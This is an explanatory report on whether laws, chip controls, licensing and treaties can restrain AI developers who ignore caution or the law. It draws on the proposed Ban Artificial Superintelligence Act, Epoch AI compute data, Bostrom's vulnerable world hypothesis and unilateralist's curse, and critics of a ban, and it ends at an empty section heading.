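# Can regulation restrain AI developers who ignore caution or the law?

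## The question and the actors it concerns

Regulation of frontier AI is governments' attempt to limit the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day and the people who build them. The strictest proposals would forbid superintelligence, an AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all fields of interest. Their supporters fear that such a system could escape human control or put weapons of mass destruction within reach of many more people. Among opponents' several objections is that a ban may fail to stop the people who most need to be stopped. This objection would hold even if the danger were real and the ban did no harm.

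In September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which would prohibit any person or entity from developing or deploying superintelligence. The bill defines superintelligence more loosely than usual, so an AI that matches human performance across a broad range of tasks would count. A company that broke the ban would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", and a person would face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The House version would also pause work on any system trained with at least 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations until a new federal department had staff and safety rules, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Neither version has become law, and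 the Trump administration has ruled out mandatory licensing of new models before release. Sanders intends to reintroduce the bill when the new Congress meets in January, as TechRadar reported in *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

A law might forbid certain AI projects, and somebody might start one anyway. Whether the law can restrain that project depends a good deal on who is running it and what they need to buy.

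### Who might go ahead

In this report, a reckless actor is a person, company or state that ignores caution or the law, but does not necessarily want to cause harm. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that someone will build a dangerous AI anyway, partly because such actors are so varied. Their variety also matters for deterrence, because a threat that deters one may not deter another.

A curious researcher wants to know whether an idea works. She has a career to lose and probably no large cluster of chips of her own, so she has to use her employer's or rent some. Prison or a heavy fine would frighten her if she expected somebody to notice, and stopping her would hardly require force beyond an ordinary arrest. But experiments grow gradually, and she may never decide to build superintelligence. *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, from Tom's Guide, reports that certain company decision-makers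 and unaffiliated individuals would face prison under the bill if they violated the law recklessly. It may therefore be a poor defence in court that she didn't think her experiment would get that far, but the threat of prison won't deter her if she doesn't think it applies to her.

A developer who sincerely thinks the danger is overstated will ignore warnings, because he has heard them and disagrees. Penalties can still deter him, since twenty years in prison or a large fine would be just as bad for him whether or not superintelligence is dangerous. But he also believes the law is holding back something good, and people sometimes accept punishment for a belief like that. More often, he would probably move to a country that has no such law, where only that country's government could arrest him.

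A company racing for profit can treat a fine as another cost. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, according to the research institute Epoch AI in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), so a fine of $500 million would add one per cent to that bill. Haste has already led companies to neglect precautions. xAI (now SpaceXAI) hastily assembled gas turbines, reportedly without pollution controls, to power the Memphis data centre where it trained Grok 4, according to Ostrovsky (2026) in *What you need to know about AI energy use*. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe further cases of leading companies falling short of their own safety commitments, and they argue that competition pushes even well-meaning developers to do the same.

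A company is unusually exposed to legal enforcement. It has offices, bank accounts and executives with families, and it wants to sell its product, which is hard to do if the product is illegal. The bill provides for imprisoning executives and revoking the company's authorization to operate, and both are much harder to treat as a business expense than a fine is. If a government can close a company by court order, it seldom needs to threaten force against it.

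Those enforcement methods don't work on a state running a covert project, meaning AI development hidden from the authorities or treaty partners entitled to know of it. No outside court can imprison a government, and a fine works only if the government is willing to pay it. Other states can threaten to impose sanctions, cut off supplies or, at the extreme, bomb the data centre. Such threats might well work on a weak state, but a nuclear-armed one would reasonably doubt that anyone would carry them out. In either case, the threat has no effect until somebody finds out about the project. A government that suspects its rivals of cheating also has a motive to cheat.

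The last of the five actors is someone who hopes to end civilization and expects to die with it. He has no reason to fear a fine, a prison sentence or an air strike, so these threats don't deter him. Police can still physically stop him, and suppliers can refuse him what he needs. He is probably the rarest of the five, and he is currently poorly equipped to build frontier AI.

Nobody can test these judgements about motives against prosecutions, because the bill is not yet law. They suggest that punishment has the most influence on companies and their staff, while restraining a hostile individual, and often a state, depends almost entirely on whether outsiders can detect the project or deny it materials.

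### What it takes to build frontier AI

Developers make a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, by training it. Software repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, as it processes a very large amount of text and other data. One complete round of this process is a training run. Engineers measure its size in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. "Compute" means both the computing work and the chips that do it.

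Recent frontier training runs take around 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Ostrovsky estimates that if everyone on Earth did one of those calculations every second, they would finish in about 400 million years. The largest run with a public estimate is still Grok 4's, which Epoch AI puts at about 5×10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. The model was released in July 2025. Its training used about 246 million hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips and 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity, and cost $490 million, although Epoch AI warns that these figures rest largely on vague public statements by xAI. Doing that much computing in three months would take roughly 114,000 chips running continuously.

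The compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). In the sixteen months after Grok 4's release, at least one developer has therefore probably trained a model with more compute, but outsiders don't know how much the newer models used.

They can see the data centres much more clearly. Epoch AI estimates in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) that the largest by electrical capacity in November 2026 was the New Carlisle site that Amazon runs for Anthropic, at about 1,037 megawatts. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 followed at 946 megawatts and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene at 824. The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Colossus 2 has the most computing capacity, equivalent to 1.5 million H100 chips. A site of this size takes about two years to build, and Epoch's staff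 follow the work through satellite images, permits and visible cooling equipment.

Smaller sites are harder to find, especially those below 100 megawatts. That may sound like a detail, but it isn't. With the same ratio of chips to power as Colossus 2, a 100-megawatt site would hold about 160,000 H100-equivalents, which on paper is enough to repeat the Grok 4 run in a little over two months. So a project on the scale of mid-2025 could already fit into the part of the map that public trackers cover poorly. (Governments have better means of looking, and how much better is a question about verification, the methods by which one party checks that another is keeping to agreed rules.)

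Chips are the input that outsiders can most easily withhold. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives three reasons: chips are physical objects that a seller can refuse to hand over, their output is easy to measure, and a handful of companies dominate chip design, fabrication and the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Ownership is also concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs, and a developer that rents can quickly lose access if the chips' owner or the government decides to cut it off. But the leading developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, so a regulator who watched only those developers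 would miss many chips.

Outsiders can see only part of what an AI developer spends. The price of the final training run understates the total, because most of the computing goes on experiments, trial models and synthetic data. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) puts OpenAI's spending on research and development compute at about $5 billion in 2024, with only a tenth of it going to the final runs of released models. For two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, the totals were $141 million and $216 million. Those two figures became public because both companies listed their shares in Hong Kong. Private companies and government ministries have no such duty to disclose their spending.

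The same work bears on how much a reckless developer must spend. If most of the money goes to finding out what works, a follower that learns this from the leader could avoid much of that spending. Denain and Wu looked for signs of this and found mixed evidence. MiniMax devoted a larger share of its spending to final runs, as expected, but Z.ai did not, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

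It is hard to keep skilled people from developers who ignore caution or the law, because nobody can confiscate what an engineer knows. But a large project needs a large staff, and each member is a possible whistleblower. According to Baker and colleagues, how well this safeguard works depends on the number and loyalty of the accomplices.

Algorithms and data are the hardest inputs to contain. Ideas spread through publications and rumour, and a rival can train its own model on a leading model's answers. Anthropic says MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude in this way. Finished models can spread too. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone with the hardware can run and modify it, and no later law can recall the copies. The main physical inputs a regulator can control are therefore chips and the electricity that powers them, and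 this control weakens as the compute needed for a given capability falls.

### What "restrain" can mean

People who disagree about whether regulation can restrain a reckless developer may mean different things by "restrain". It can mean that the law prevents the project, that the project succeeds but years later, that the authorities detect it in time to intervene before it finishes, or that the violator continues with so few resources that it stays far behind the frontier.

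Whether American export controls on AI chips work depends on what they are expected to do. They have not prevented China from assembling large AI computers. Huawei runs a data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia on its own Ascend chips, and Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that it has the computing power of about 81,000 H100s. Chinese developers can train models on such chips at extra cost, though they prefer Western ones when they can get them, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*.

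The controls look much better on the other tests. According to Epoch AI's record of data centres, Horinger has roughly the capacity today that the world's largest known site had in August 2024, which puts it a little over two years behind. Colossus 2 has about eighteen times Horinger's capacity. Horinger is also visible from orbit early enough for a government to act if it had grounds to.

Horinger is a workaround, and these figures don't show that Huawei broke a rule to build it. It also isn't China's largest site, since Alibaba's at Zhangbei had reached about 130,000 H100-equivalents by January 2026. A rule can hold a company back even when the company breaks it on a large scale. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable high-bandwidth memory (a scarce component of AI chips) in 2028 as China's whole domestic supply could offer it, its output would still be only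 about 11% of Nvidia's.

It is harder to say how much of the gap the controls explain, because Chinese chipmakers also have other weaknesses, such as unreliable software. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an article published by the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that the controls matter a great deal. According to the article, exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give the country more AI computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. The article argues for keeping the controls, which may have shaped this comparison, but the comparison does at least address what would happen without them.

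Whether it is enough to delay a developer or keep it far behind depends on the danger. Keeping it two years behind is a success if the fear is that it will overtake its rivals. But if the fear is that any AI above some fixed level of capability could cause a catastrophe, the lagging developer will still reach that level, and the delay helps only if others use the time well. If a ban stops every lawful developer, they also can't maintain their lead over a violator who keeps going.

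Three instruments are under debate, and the Sanders and Casar bill allows for all of them. Under monitoring, an authority watches chips, data centres and AI systems to learn who is building what. Under licensing, a developer needs the government's permission before it trains or releases a system above some threshold. Under an international agreement, states accept common limits and some way to verify each other's compliance.

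## Bostrom's argument that someone will build it anyway

Monitoring, licensing and treaties can prevent a dangerous AI only if they reach everyone who can build one. Nick Bostrom doubts that they will. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he considers an intelligence explosion, in which machines design better machines until human intelligence is far behind. He compares humanity to small children playing with a bomb. A sensible child would put the bomb down, leave the room and fetch an adult. But there are many children, each with a separate trigger, and Bostrom thinks there is almost no chance that all of them will be sensible. He predicts that "some little idiot is bound to press the ignite button" out of curiosity, in the wording readers have posted on Goodreads' *Superintelligence Quotes*.

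Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. Many actors will be able to build a dangerously powerful AI.
2. Their motives and judgements will differ enough that some of them want to go ahead.
3. Neither the law nor their own caution will stop all of those who want to.
4. A single success is enough for a catastrophe.

Anyone who thinks regulation can work has to reject one of these or find a way to make it false.

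Only a few companies and governments can afford a training run like Grok 4's, so few actors have the capability today. Bostrom's argument is about a later time, when better methods and cheaper chips have put the capability within reach of many more people.

The claim about motives is easier to defend. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom reasons that a randomly chosen person has some small chance of wanting to do almost any imprudent or immoral thing, so a large enough population will contain somebody who does it. The people who can build frontier AI are not a random sample. Employers interview them and colleagues work beside them, but selection can also make matters worse. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, point out that people who think an initiative harmful may never acquire the means to carry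 it out, so those who do have the means will tend to be its enthusiasts.

The law never stops everyone. Bostrom notes that states try hard to prevent murder and people still commit it. But murder doesn't require a data center that draws as much power as a city, as building a dangerous AI might. If only ten organizations could build one, a government might well stop all ten, even though it can't stop every murder in a country of millions. The claim that the law will miss somebody therefore depends heavily on the claim that many actors will be able to build a dangerous AI.

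Whether one success is enough depends on how much damage a single AI can do. Bostrom's 2019 paper gives a way to think about this, though it isn't mainly about AI.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. He thinks humanity has avoided a black ball through luck, since nobody has been especially careful.

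Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization has sufficiently left the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a drop of more than 50 per cent in world economic output lasting over a decade. He treats the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

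The semi-anarchic default condition is roughly the world as it is now, and Bostrom defines it by three features:

- **Limited preventive policing.** States can't watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to break the law, even when more than 99 per cent of the population strongly objects to the act.
- **Limited global governance.** No reliable mechanism exists for solving global coordination problems, particularly where vital national security interests are at stake.
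- **Diverse motives.** Many actors care a good deal about money, power, status or comfort, and a few would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

Bostrom illustrates the danger with an alternative history. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. An actual bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. Bostrom imagines a world in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass.

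Szilard would want to keep this secret, but most physicists will ignore him if he asks them to stop publishing without saying why, and explaining would let more people know. Suppose he persuades the American government to ban nuclear physics outside guarded laboratories. Universities close their physics departments, and the students they expel wonder what the secret is. Some work it out. One tells a friend to show off, and another publishes it because he thinks the ban is wrong. Scientists abroad discover it for themselves.

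The government could try to confiscate the ingredients instead, but glass, metal and batteries are everywhere. Before it could collect them, nihilists, extortionists and people who just wanted to see what would happen would destroy many cities. In what Bostrom calls the optimistic version, the survivors live without glass or electricity under constant police surveillance. In the pessimistic version, society collapses until nobody can assemble a bomb anymore.

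Treaties helped limit the spread of nuclear weapons, but it also helped a great deal that the weapons require materials that are hard to produce. Frontier AI depends on advanced chips, which are scarce and traceable like enriched uranium. But its algorithms and finished models can spread as easily as the secret in Bostrom's thought experiment, in which Szilard discovers how to make a nuclear bomb from common materials.

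Bostrom accepts that restricting materials is an excellent defence against some threats, but it fails when the ingredients are already everywhere or too many parts of the economy need them. By his reasoning, controlling chips could contain reckless AI developers for as long as dangerous AI needs many specialised chips. He and the supporters of chip controls disagree less about whether the controls work than about how long they will stay effective and how much they will miss.

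### How much damage one success does

The easier it is to cause a disaster, the less destructive each disaster has to be to endanger civilization. Bostrom compares two cases in which five semi-skilled people need a year to make a weapon. In the first, the weapon is a single bulky nuclear device of a few kilotons. Some terrorist group would probably manage to build one, but most cities would survive. In the second, the weapon is a germ that could kill billions after a single release, and Bostrom thinks civilization would probably last only a few more years.

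The two teams are equally skilled and equally likely to succeed, but one success is enough only with the germ. Reckless AI projects could resemble either case. If a covert project produces a model that helps criminals break into computers, the damage could be severe, but other people would have time to respond. A superintelligence that nobody can control would be much more like the germ. A critic could therefore accept that someone will break the rules but reject the conclusion, arguing that the rest of the world could cope with what that person builds. Whether the critic is right depends on how dangerous superintelligence is, which can't be settled by arguing about the limits of law.

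Bostrom estimates that halving the "apocalyptic residual", the people who want destruction, might reduce the risk from easily used weapons by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows beforehand how powerful such a weapon would be. It might let an average person kill a million people, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone, and he treats these as roughly equally likely. The number of attackers needed to devastate civilization is therefore uncertain by several factors of ten.

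Halving the residual saves civilization only if the original number of attackers would have destroyed it and half that number would not. A factor of two is about 0.3 of a factor of ten on a logarithmic scale. If the possibilities are spread evenly over four factors of ten, halving the residual helps in about 7.5 per cent of cases, compared with 10 per cent over three factors and 5 per cent over six. This rough estimate rests on an assumption about ignorance, and Bostrom has no data on how many such people there are. It explains why he puts little faith in education or screening as a complete defence.

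### Where a reckless AI project fits

Bostrom sorts the ways in which technology could devastate civilization into four types.

| Type | Bostrom's example | How the devastation comes about |
|---|---|---|
| Type-1 | Easy nukes | Mass destruction becomes so easy that the apocalyptic residual can carry it out |
| Type-2a | A safe nuclear first strike | A few powerful actors can cause devastation and have an incentive to do so |
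| Type-2b | Much worse global warming | A great many actors each gain by doing slight damage, and the damage adds up |
| Type-0 | A physics experiment that converts the planet into "strange matter" | A technology carries a hidden risk that even well-coordinated users would have accepted by mistake |

The curious or overconfident AI developer doesn't clearly fit any of Bostrom's types. Type-1 looks closest because it also involves many people with dangerous tools. But Bostrom defines Type-1 by the "apocalyptic residual", the people who would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves, whereas a reckless developer expects his AI to work and doesn't want to destroy anything.

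Bostrom's "Castle Bravissimo" case is more helpful. During the Second World War, American scientists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They calculated that it wouldn't, and they were right. In 1954, before the Castle Bravo test, other American scientists calculated that a new hydrogen bomb would yield about 6 megatons and at most 8. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute. Bostrom asks what would have happened if the error had been in the earlier calculation and the atmosphere really could burn.

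He then supposes that the wartime scientists had found a 1 per cent chance of ending all life, and had known that ten more years of study would settle the matter. They would have wanted everyone to wait, but they would also have feared that Hitler might not, and they might have gone ahead to keep Germany from getting the bomb first. Neither side wants a catastrophe, but each accepts a small chance of one because it can't trust the other to hold back.

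For this reason Bostrom places the case mostly in Type-2a, and in a note he puts a race to superintelligence there too. A leading developer may have to choose between launching its AI before it is safe and losing its lead to somebody who will take greater risks. Companies and states that race each other fit this description well. They need a way to trust that their rivals are also holding back, which is why Bostrom's remedy for Type-2a is global governance. There are also few of them, so changing the attitudes of two or three could make a real difference, whereas changing the minds of half the apocalyptic residual would do little.

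A lone researcher in some future decade who can afford to build a dangerous AI and wants to know whether it will work is harder to place in Bostrom's categories. She isn't in the apocalyptic residual, and no rival is forcing her to build it. Type-0 doesn't fit either, because Bostrom reserves it for technologies that people would have agreed to use if they had coordinated properly. In her case, most people have agreed not to use the technology, and she disagrees.

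Bostrom dismisses deterrence mainly because some offenders don't care what happens to them. He argues that punishment therefore can't protect the world from a sufficiently destructive technology, even if the police catch every offender. But a curious researcher does care what happens to her, so a government could still deter her by making the law clearer and detection more likely.

### The unilateralist's curse

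Bostrom and his co-authors make a separate argument about the person who simply disagrees, and it holds even if everyone means well. They call the problem the unilateralist's curse.

Suppose that N developers are each able to build a certain AI, and that each wants to build it only if doing so would be good for the world. Its true value, V*, is negative, so nobody should. But none of them knows V*. Each makes an estimate, which equals V* plus a random error, and goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. Let F(d) be the probability that a developer's error is no larger than d. A developer wrongly goes ahead when the error is large enough to turn a negative value into a positive estimate, and the probability of this is

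p = 1 − F(−V*).

If the errors are independent, the chance that all N hold back is (1 − p) multiplied by itself N times. The chance that at least one goes ahead is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>.

The table gives this chance for two values of p.

| Number of developers | Each has a 5% chance of wrongly going ahead | Each has a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% |
| 5 | 23% | 5% |
| 20 | 64% | 18% |
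| 100 | 99% | 63% |

These percentages follow from the formula, and nobody has measured how likely a real developer is to misjudge superintelligence. If errors follow a bell curve, a 5 per cent chance of misjudging the project means that its true value lies about 1.6 standard deviations below zero. The harm is then well over the size of a typical misjudgement, and 19 developers in 20 would be expected to see that the project is a bad idea. Bostrom and colleagues work through a case where the true value is only one standard deviation below zero. Each agent then errs about 16 per cent of the time, and with only four agents the chance that at least one goes ahead is about half.

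The developers in the model are unselfish and judge correctly on average, so a poll of them would probably give the right answer. But the developer with the highest estimate decides, and the highest of many estimates is usually too high. Economists call the same problem in auctions the winner's curse, since the bidder who most overrates an oil field ends up buying it.

Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, a wealthy Australian landowner. Many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia in the mid-nineteenth century. Austin did so in 1859, for a touch of home and some hunting, and the rabbits' descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. Another example is the American magazine *The Progressive*, whose staff pieced together the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb in the late 1970s and published it. Probably only four governments had known the secret, and each had chosen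 to keep it. The journalists acted on principle, because they thought secrecy was feeding the Cold War. Bostrom and colleagues leave open whether the journalists were wrong.

The table also suggests that a regulator should first try to keep the number of capable developers small, since this is much more useful than reducing the number after it has grown. Halving the number from twenty to ten lowers the risk from 64 to 40 per cent, while halving it from a hundred to fifty lowers the risk only from 99 to 92 per cent.

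A regulator can also lower each developer's chance of completing a forbidden project without reducing the number of developers. With twenty developers, lowering that chance from 5 to 1 per cent lowers the chance that at least one succeeds from 64 to 18 per cent. Deterrence could do this, and so could detection, if the authorities caught four out of every five forbidden projects before they were finished. Enforcement can therefore make a large difference without deterring or catching everyone. But 18 per cent is still far too high if the outcome is the end of civilization, so even good enforcement doesn't fully answer Bostrom's pessimism.

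In the table, each developer faces the choice once, but the risk grows if they face it repeatedly. If twenty developers face it every year, each with a 1 per cent chance of going wrong each time, the chance that at least one goes wrong within five years is 63 per cent.

### Does the arithmetic apply to AI developers?

The formula depends on the developers making their mistakes independently, and in AI they probably don't. They read the same papers, hire from one another and test similar models. If twenty developers fell into five camps whose members always agreed, the chance that at least one went ahead would be 23 per cent instead of 64 per cent. If all twenty always agreed, it would be 5 per cent, the same as for a single developer.

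This objection is correct, so 64 per cent can't be used as a forecast. But the problem remains. Shared evidence makes people's errors more alike, but those errors still vary with temperament, ideology and national interest, and Bostrom is worried about the unusual actors. Shared errors are also dangerous. If everyone has made the same mistake, several developers will go ahead at once, and the regulators, who have read the same papers, may well have approved it.

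Another reply is that sensible people would allow for the curse. An experienced bidder knows that winning an auction suggests she overestimated the item's value, so she bids less. Similarly, a developer who finds that she alone wants to go ahead could take this as evidence that she is wrong. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how cautious she should be in a simple case where project values and the errors in estimating them both follow a standard bell curve. With two agents, each should act only if she estimates the project's value at more than 0.54, and with four the threshold rises to 1.

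Using the higher threshold reduces the risk considerably. In the earlier example of a project whose true value is −1, four agents who act on any positive estimate will go wrong about half the time. If all four use the higher threshold, the chance drops to about 9 per cent, but if one of them ignores it, the chance is about 21 per cent. The benefit grows with the number of agents who use the higher threshold, and reckless ones won't. To set her threshold, a developer must also estimate how many others could act, which is hard if some of them are working in secret. Bostrom and his co-authors doubt that people can usually reason in this way.

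Bostrom and his co-authors prefer a moral rule, the "principle of conformity", under which someone in this position should become less willing to act alone, by enough to remove the unilateralist's curse. She can still believe the others are wrong, as long as she doesn't act on that belief. One way to follow the rule is to vote and accept the result. If five developers each have an independent 5 per cent chance of misjudging a project, the chance that a majority gets it wrong is about 0.1 per cent, compared with 23 per cent if any one of them can decide.

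Another way to avoid the curse is to obey the law, if the law already takes the decision away from individuals. Here, "someone will do it anyway" is an argument for regulation, because a common rule replaces the most optimistic person's judgement with something nearer to the average. People often hear it as an argument against regulation. But states are also separate actors. Bostrom and colleagues warn that if everyone obeys national law, the curse moves to the level of states, and the country with the most favourable view of the project is the most likely to allow it. A developer could move there without breaking any law.

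A treaty could close that gap, but the same arithmetic applies to refusals. If every signatory must ratify the treaty before it takes effect, one mistaken refusal can block it. With twenty states and a 5 per cent chance that each refuses by mistake, the treaty fails 64 per cent of the time. Negotiators can avoid this by not requiring unanimity, though the states that stay out may be the ones whose participation matters most.

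Bostrom and colleagues admit that history is awkward for their principle, because many people who acted alone against the opinion of their time turned out to be right. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was, although most of his colleagues with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. In an earlier draft, *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) also consider Galileo, who on a strict reading of the principle should have obeyed the Church. They call this implication embarrassing.

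They reply that people may remember the successful rebels and forget the others. Most societies may also have been so deferential that the curse did some good by pushing the other way. Or humanity may have been lucky, because everyone who bet on new knowledge was in effect making the same bet, and it paid off. If the explanation is luck, nobody should rely on it next time. If it is excessive deference, the principle could do harm wherever people are still too deferential.

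Excessive deference is not an obvious problem among AI developers, who can earn a great deal of money and prestige by being first. The historical objection also casts doubt only on whether people ought to conform, and gives no reason to think that they will. If anything, the long record of people who acted against their peers' opinion supports the prediction that somebody will do so again.

The model probably understates the danger in one respect, because it assumes that all developers care only about the common good. A company may go ahead because it would keep the profits and share the risk with everybody else. Such a company could judge the danger correctly and still build the AI, so a penalty might change its decision but better information wouldn't.

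Given these points, Bostrom's argument strongly supports the claim that someone will probably build it, but gives weaker support to the claim that someone is "bound to". "Bound to" is right if many actors become capable of building it, or if a few are tempted repeatedly, provided that the chance for each doesn't shrink as the number grows. It is wrong if there are only five developers, all closely watched, and the risk lasts only a few years.

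### What Bostrom recommends

Bostrom rejects the familiar excuse that somebody else will build a technology anyway, because a scientist who works on it makes it arrive at least a little sooner. If her work made no difference to the date, it would be a waste of effort and she should stop for that reason. Even a month's delay could matter if the technology is dangerous every month until somebody develops a defence.

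Bostrom rejects giving up technology in general. That would mean stopping nearly all invention everywhere, which he considers unrealistic and so harmful that success would itself be an existential catastrophe. He favours selective delay, under a principle he calls differential technological development, which is to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. His examples include discouraging research on using lasers to enrich uranium, since slightly cheaper nuclear energy doesn't justify making nuclear weapons easier to build. The principle makes sense even if people will eventually invent everything that can be invented, because it still matters whether defences are developed before the weapons they protect against.

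For AI, this would support a regulation that only delays the reckless developer, provided that others use the time to build protection. Delay would help much less if no protection is possible. Bostrom says that selective delay can't solve a vulnerability if destruction stays easier than defence for a long time.

For the general case, Bostrom sees only two remedies. States would need preventive policing good enough to stop any individual or small group, including people whom no threat can deter, and the world would need governance strong enough to hold states to an agreement even when it conflicts with their vital interests. He imagines that policing could extend to continuous monitoring of everybody, a scenario he calls the "High-tech Panopticon". He also doubts that governments could wait until the danger is obvious, since surveillance systems take years to build and international agreements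 can take decades. He does not say whether these measures would be desirable overall, and says that the case against them needs weighing too.

In the meantime, Bostrom supports narrower measures. For example, a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that not everyone would own a machine for making it. Renting out chips from a few data centres would be a similar arrangement. He warns that such measures cover only some of the dangers and may be temporary.

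He has since written about the costs of waiting. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. In his simplest model people have 40 years left to live on average, and medicine developed by a superintelligence would raise this to 1,400. If the chance that it kills everyone is x, building it at once increases life expectancy whenever

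(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97 per cent. More elaborate versions allow for safety research that makes the AI less dangerous over time. In many of these the best course is to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before putting it fully to use.

The 97 per cent figure looks startling mainly because Bostrom considers only the interests of people already alive, so human extinction counts only as the loss of their remaining years. Someone who also cares about future generations could reasonably accept a much longer delay, and Bostrom cites his own work from 2003 to that effect. He adds that his analysis doesn't by itself imply any particular policy.

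The same paper lists ways a pause could backfire, several of which involve reckless actors. The work might continue underground, or pass to less scrupulous developers and less cooperative states. An exemption for national security could move the work into the military, where outsiders see less of it. Parties to an international agreement might cheat through covert projects, or accuse one another of cheating and end up in conflict. Governments might also build a powerful apparatus of control to enforce the pause, which could push the world towards totalitarianism.

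Bostrom gives no probabilities for these dangers, so the list can't show that a pause would do more harm than good. Reducing some of the dangers also tends to increase others, since stricter enforcement leaves less room for covert projects but requires more of the apparatus he fears.

One item on the list concerns how long a ban could last if a government halts the training of large models while research on chips and algorithms continues. In the extreme case, Bostrom writes, the pause would last until people could run superintelligence on consumer hardware, and by then nobody could govern it. The pause would keep the number of capable developers small for years, but that number would then become enormous.

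## The view that limits bind only the law-abiding

Bostrom treats underground development as one of several ways a pause could backfire. Other writers think the risk of underground development is reason enough not to have a ban.

Much of the recent argument is about the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, released in October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. By July 2026 it had 71,390 signatures. Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025) replies by adapting an old slogan about guns: "if ASI [artificial superintelligence] is outlawed, only outlaws will develop it". It argues that research would "simply migrate" to less regulated places. It also says that China would speed up, that North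 Korea or Iran might start covert projects, and that criminals or terrorists might work from leaked code.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, made a similar argument against the Sanders and Casar bill. In its *Sanders Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation Competitiveness* (2026), Daniel Castro says that China won't stop just because the United States does, so a ban would give Beijing an advantage and leave the underlying risks in place. He had already called a ban "unilateral disarmament", according to Inside Telecom's *Banning Superintelligent AI Is a Terrible Idea*. In Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs Dean Ball Debate Ban Superintelligence*, the physicist Max Tegmark, who supports a ban, says that "But China" is the main reason people in Washington give for not regulating AI.

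### What the slogan leaves open

The slogan that only outlaws would develop superintelligence under a ban is true by definition. The important questions are how many outlaws there would be and how far they would get. People who use the slogan usually mean that somebody will break the ban, that this will move development into worse hands, and that a ban that some people break is therefore worse than no ban. Each of these claims needs different evidence.

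It takes only one developer with the means and the will to break a ban, and if Bostrom is right, such a developer is likely once many people can build dangerous AI. But people break nearly every law. A developer who breaks the ban might finish a superintelligence, or the police might arrest her in the first week. Mindplex points out that AI companies ignored a request for a six-month pause in a 2023 open letter. They broke no law, but the episode suggests that developers won't stop voluntarily, which is one reason people want a law.

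Critics who say a ban would move AI development into worse hands have to show that it would shift chips, money or engineers from careful developers to careless ones, or let the careless take the lead by stopping the careful. If reckless developers would have done the same work anyway, the ban hasn't displaced anything. *Open the Future*, from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, warns that attempts to control powerful technologies drive them underground to secretive government agencies, political movements and global corporations. But global corporations already build frontier AI openly, so critics of an AI ban need to identify a worse developer.

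To claim that having no ban is better, a critic must compare the total harm with and without one. The critic doesn't have to show displacement, because a ban that achieves nothing is worse than no ban if it has any drawback. Castro argues partly in this way. He expects advanced AI to speed up medicine and lower costs for families, and he considers many of the direst risks speculative. In ITIF's *Banning AI Superintelligence Would Be a Historic Mistake* (2025), he proposes incident monitoring and audits of high-risk systems instead of a ban. If he is right about the benefits and the risks, a ban would be a mistake even if everybody obeyed it, so this part of his case doesn't depend on lawbreakers.

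### Joy and Kurzweil

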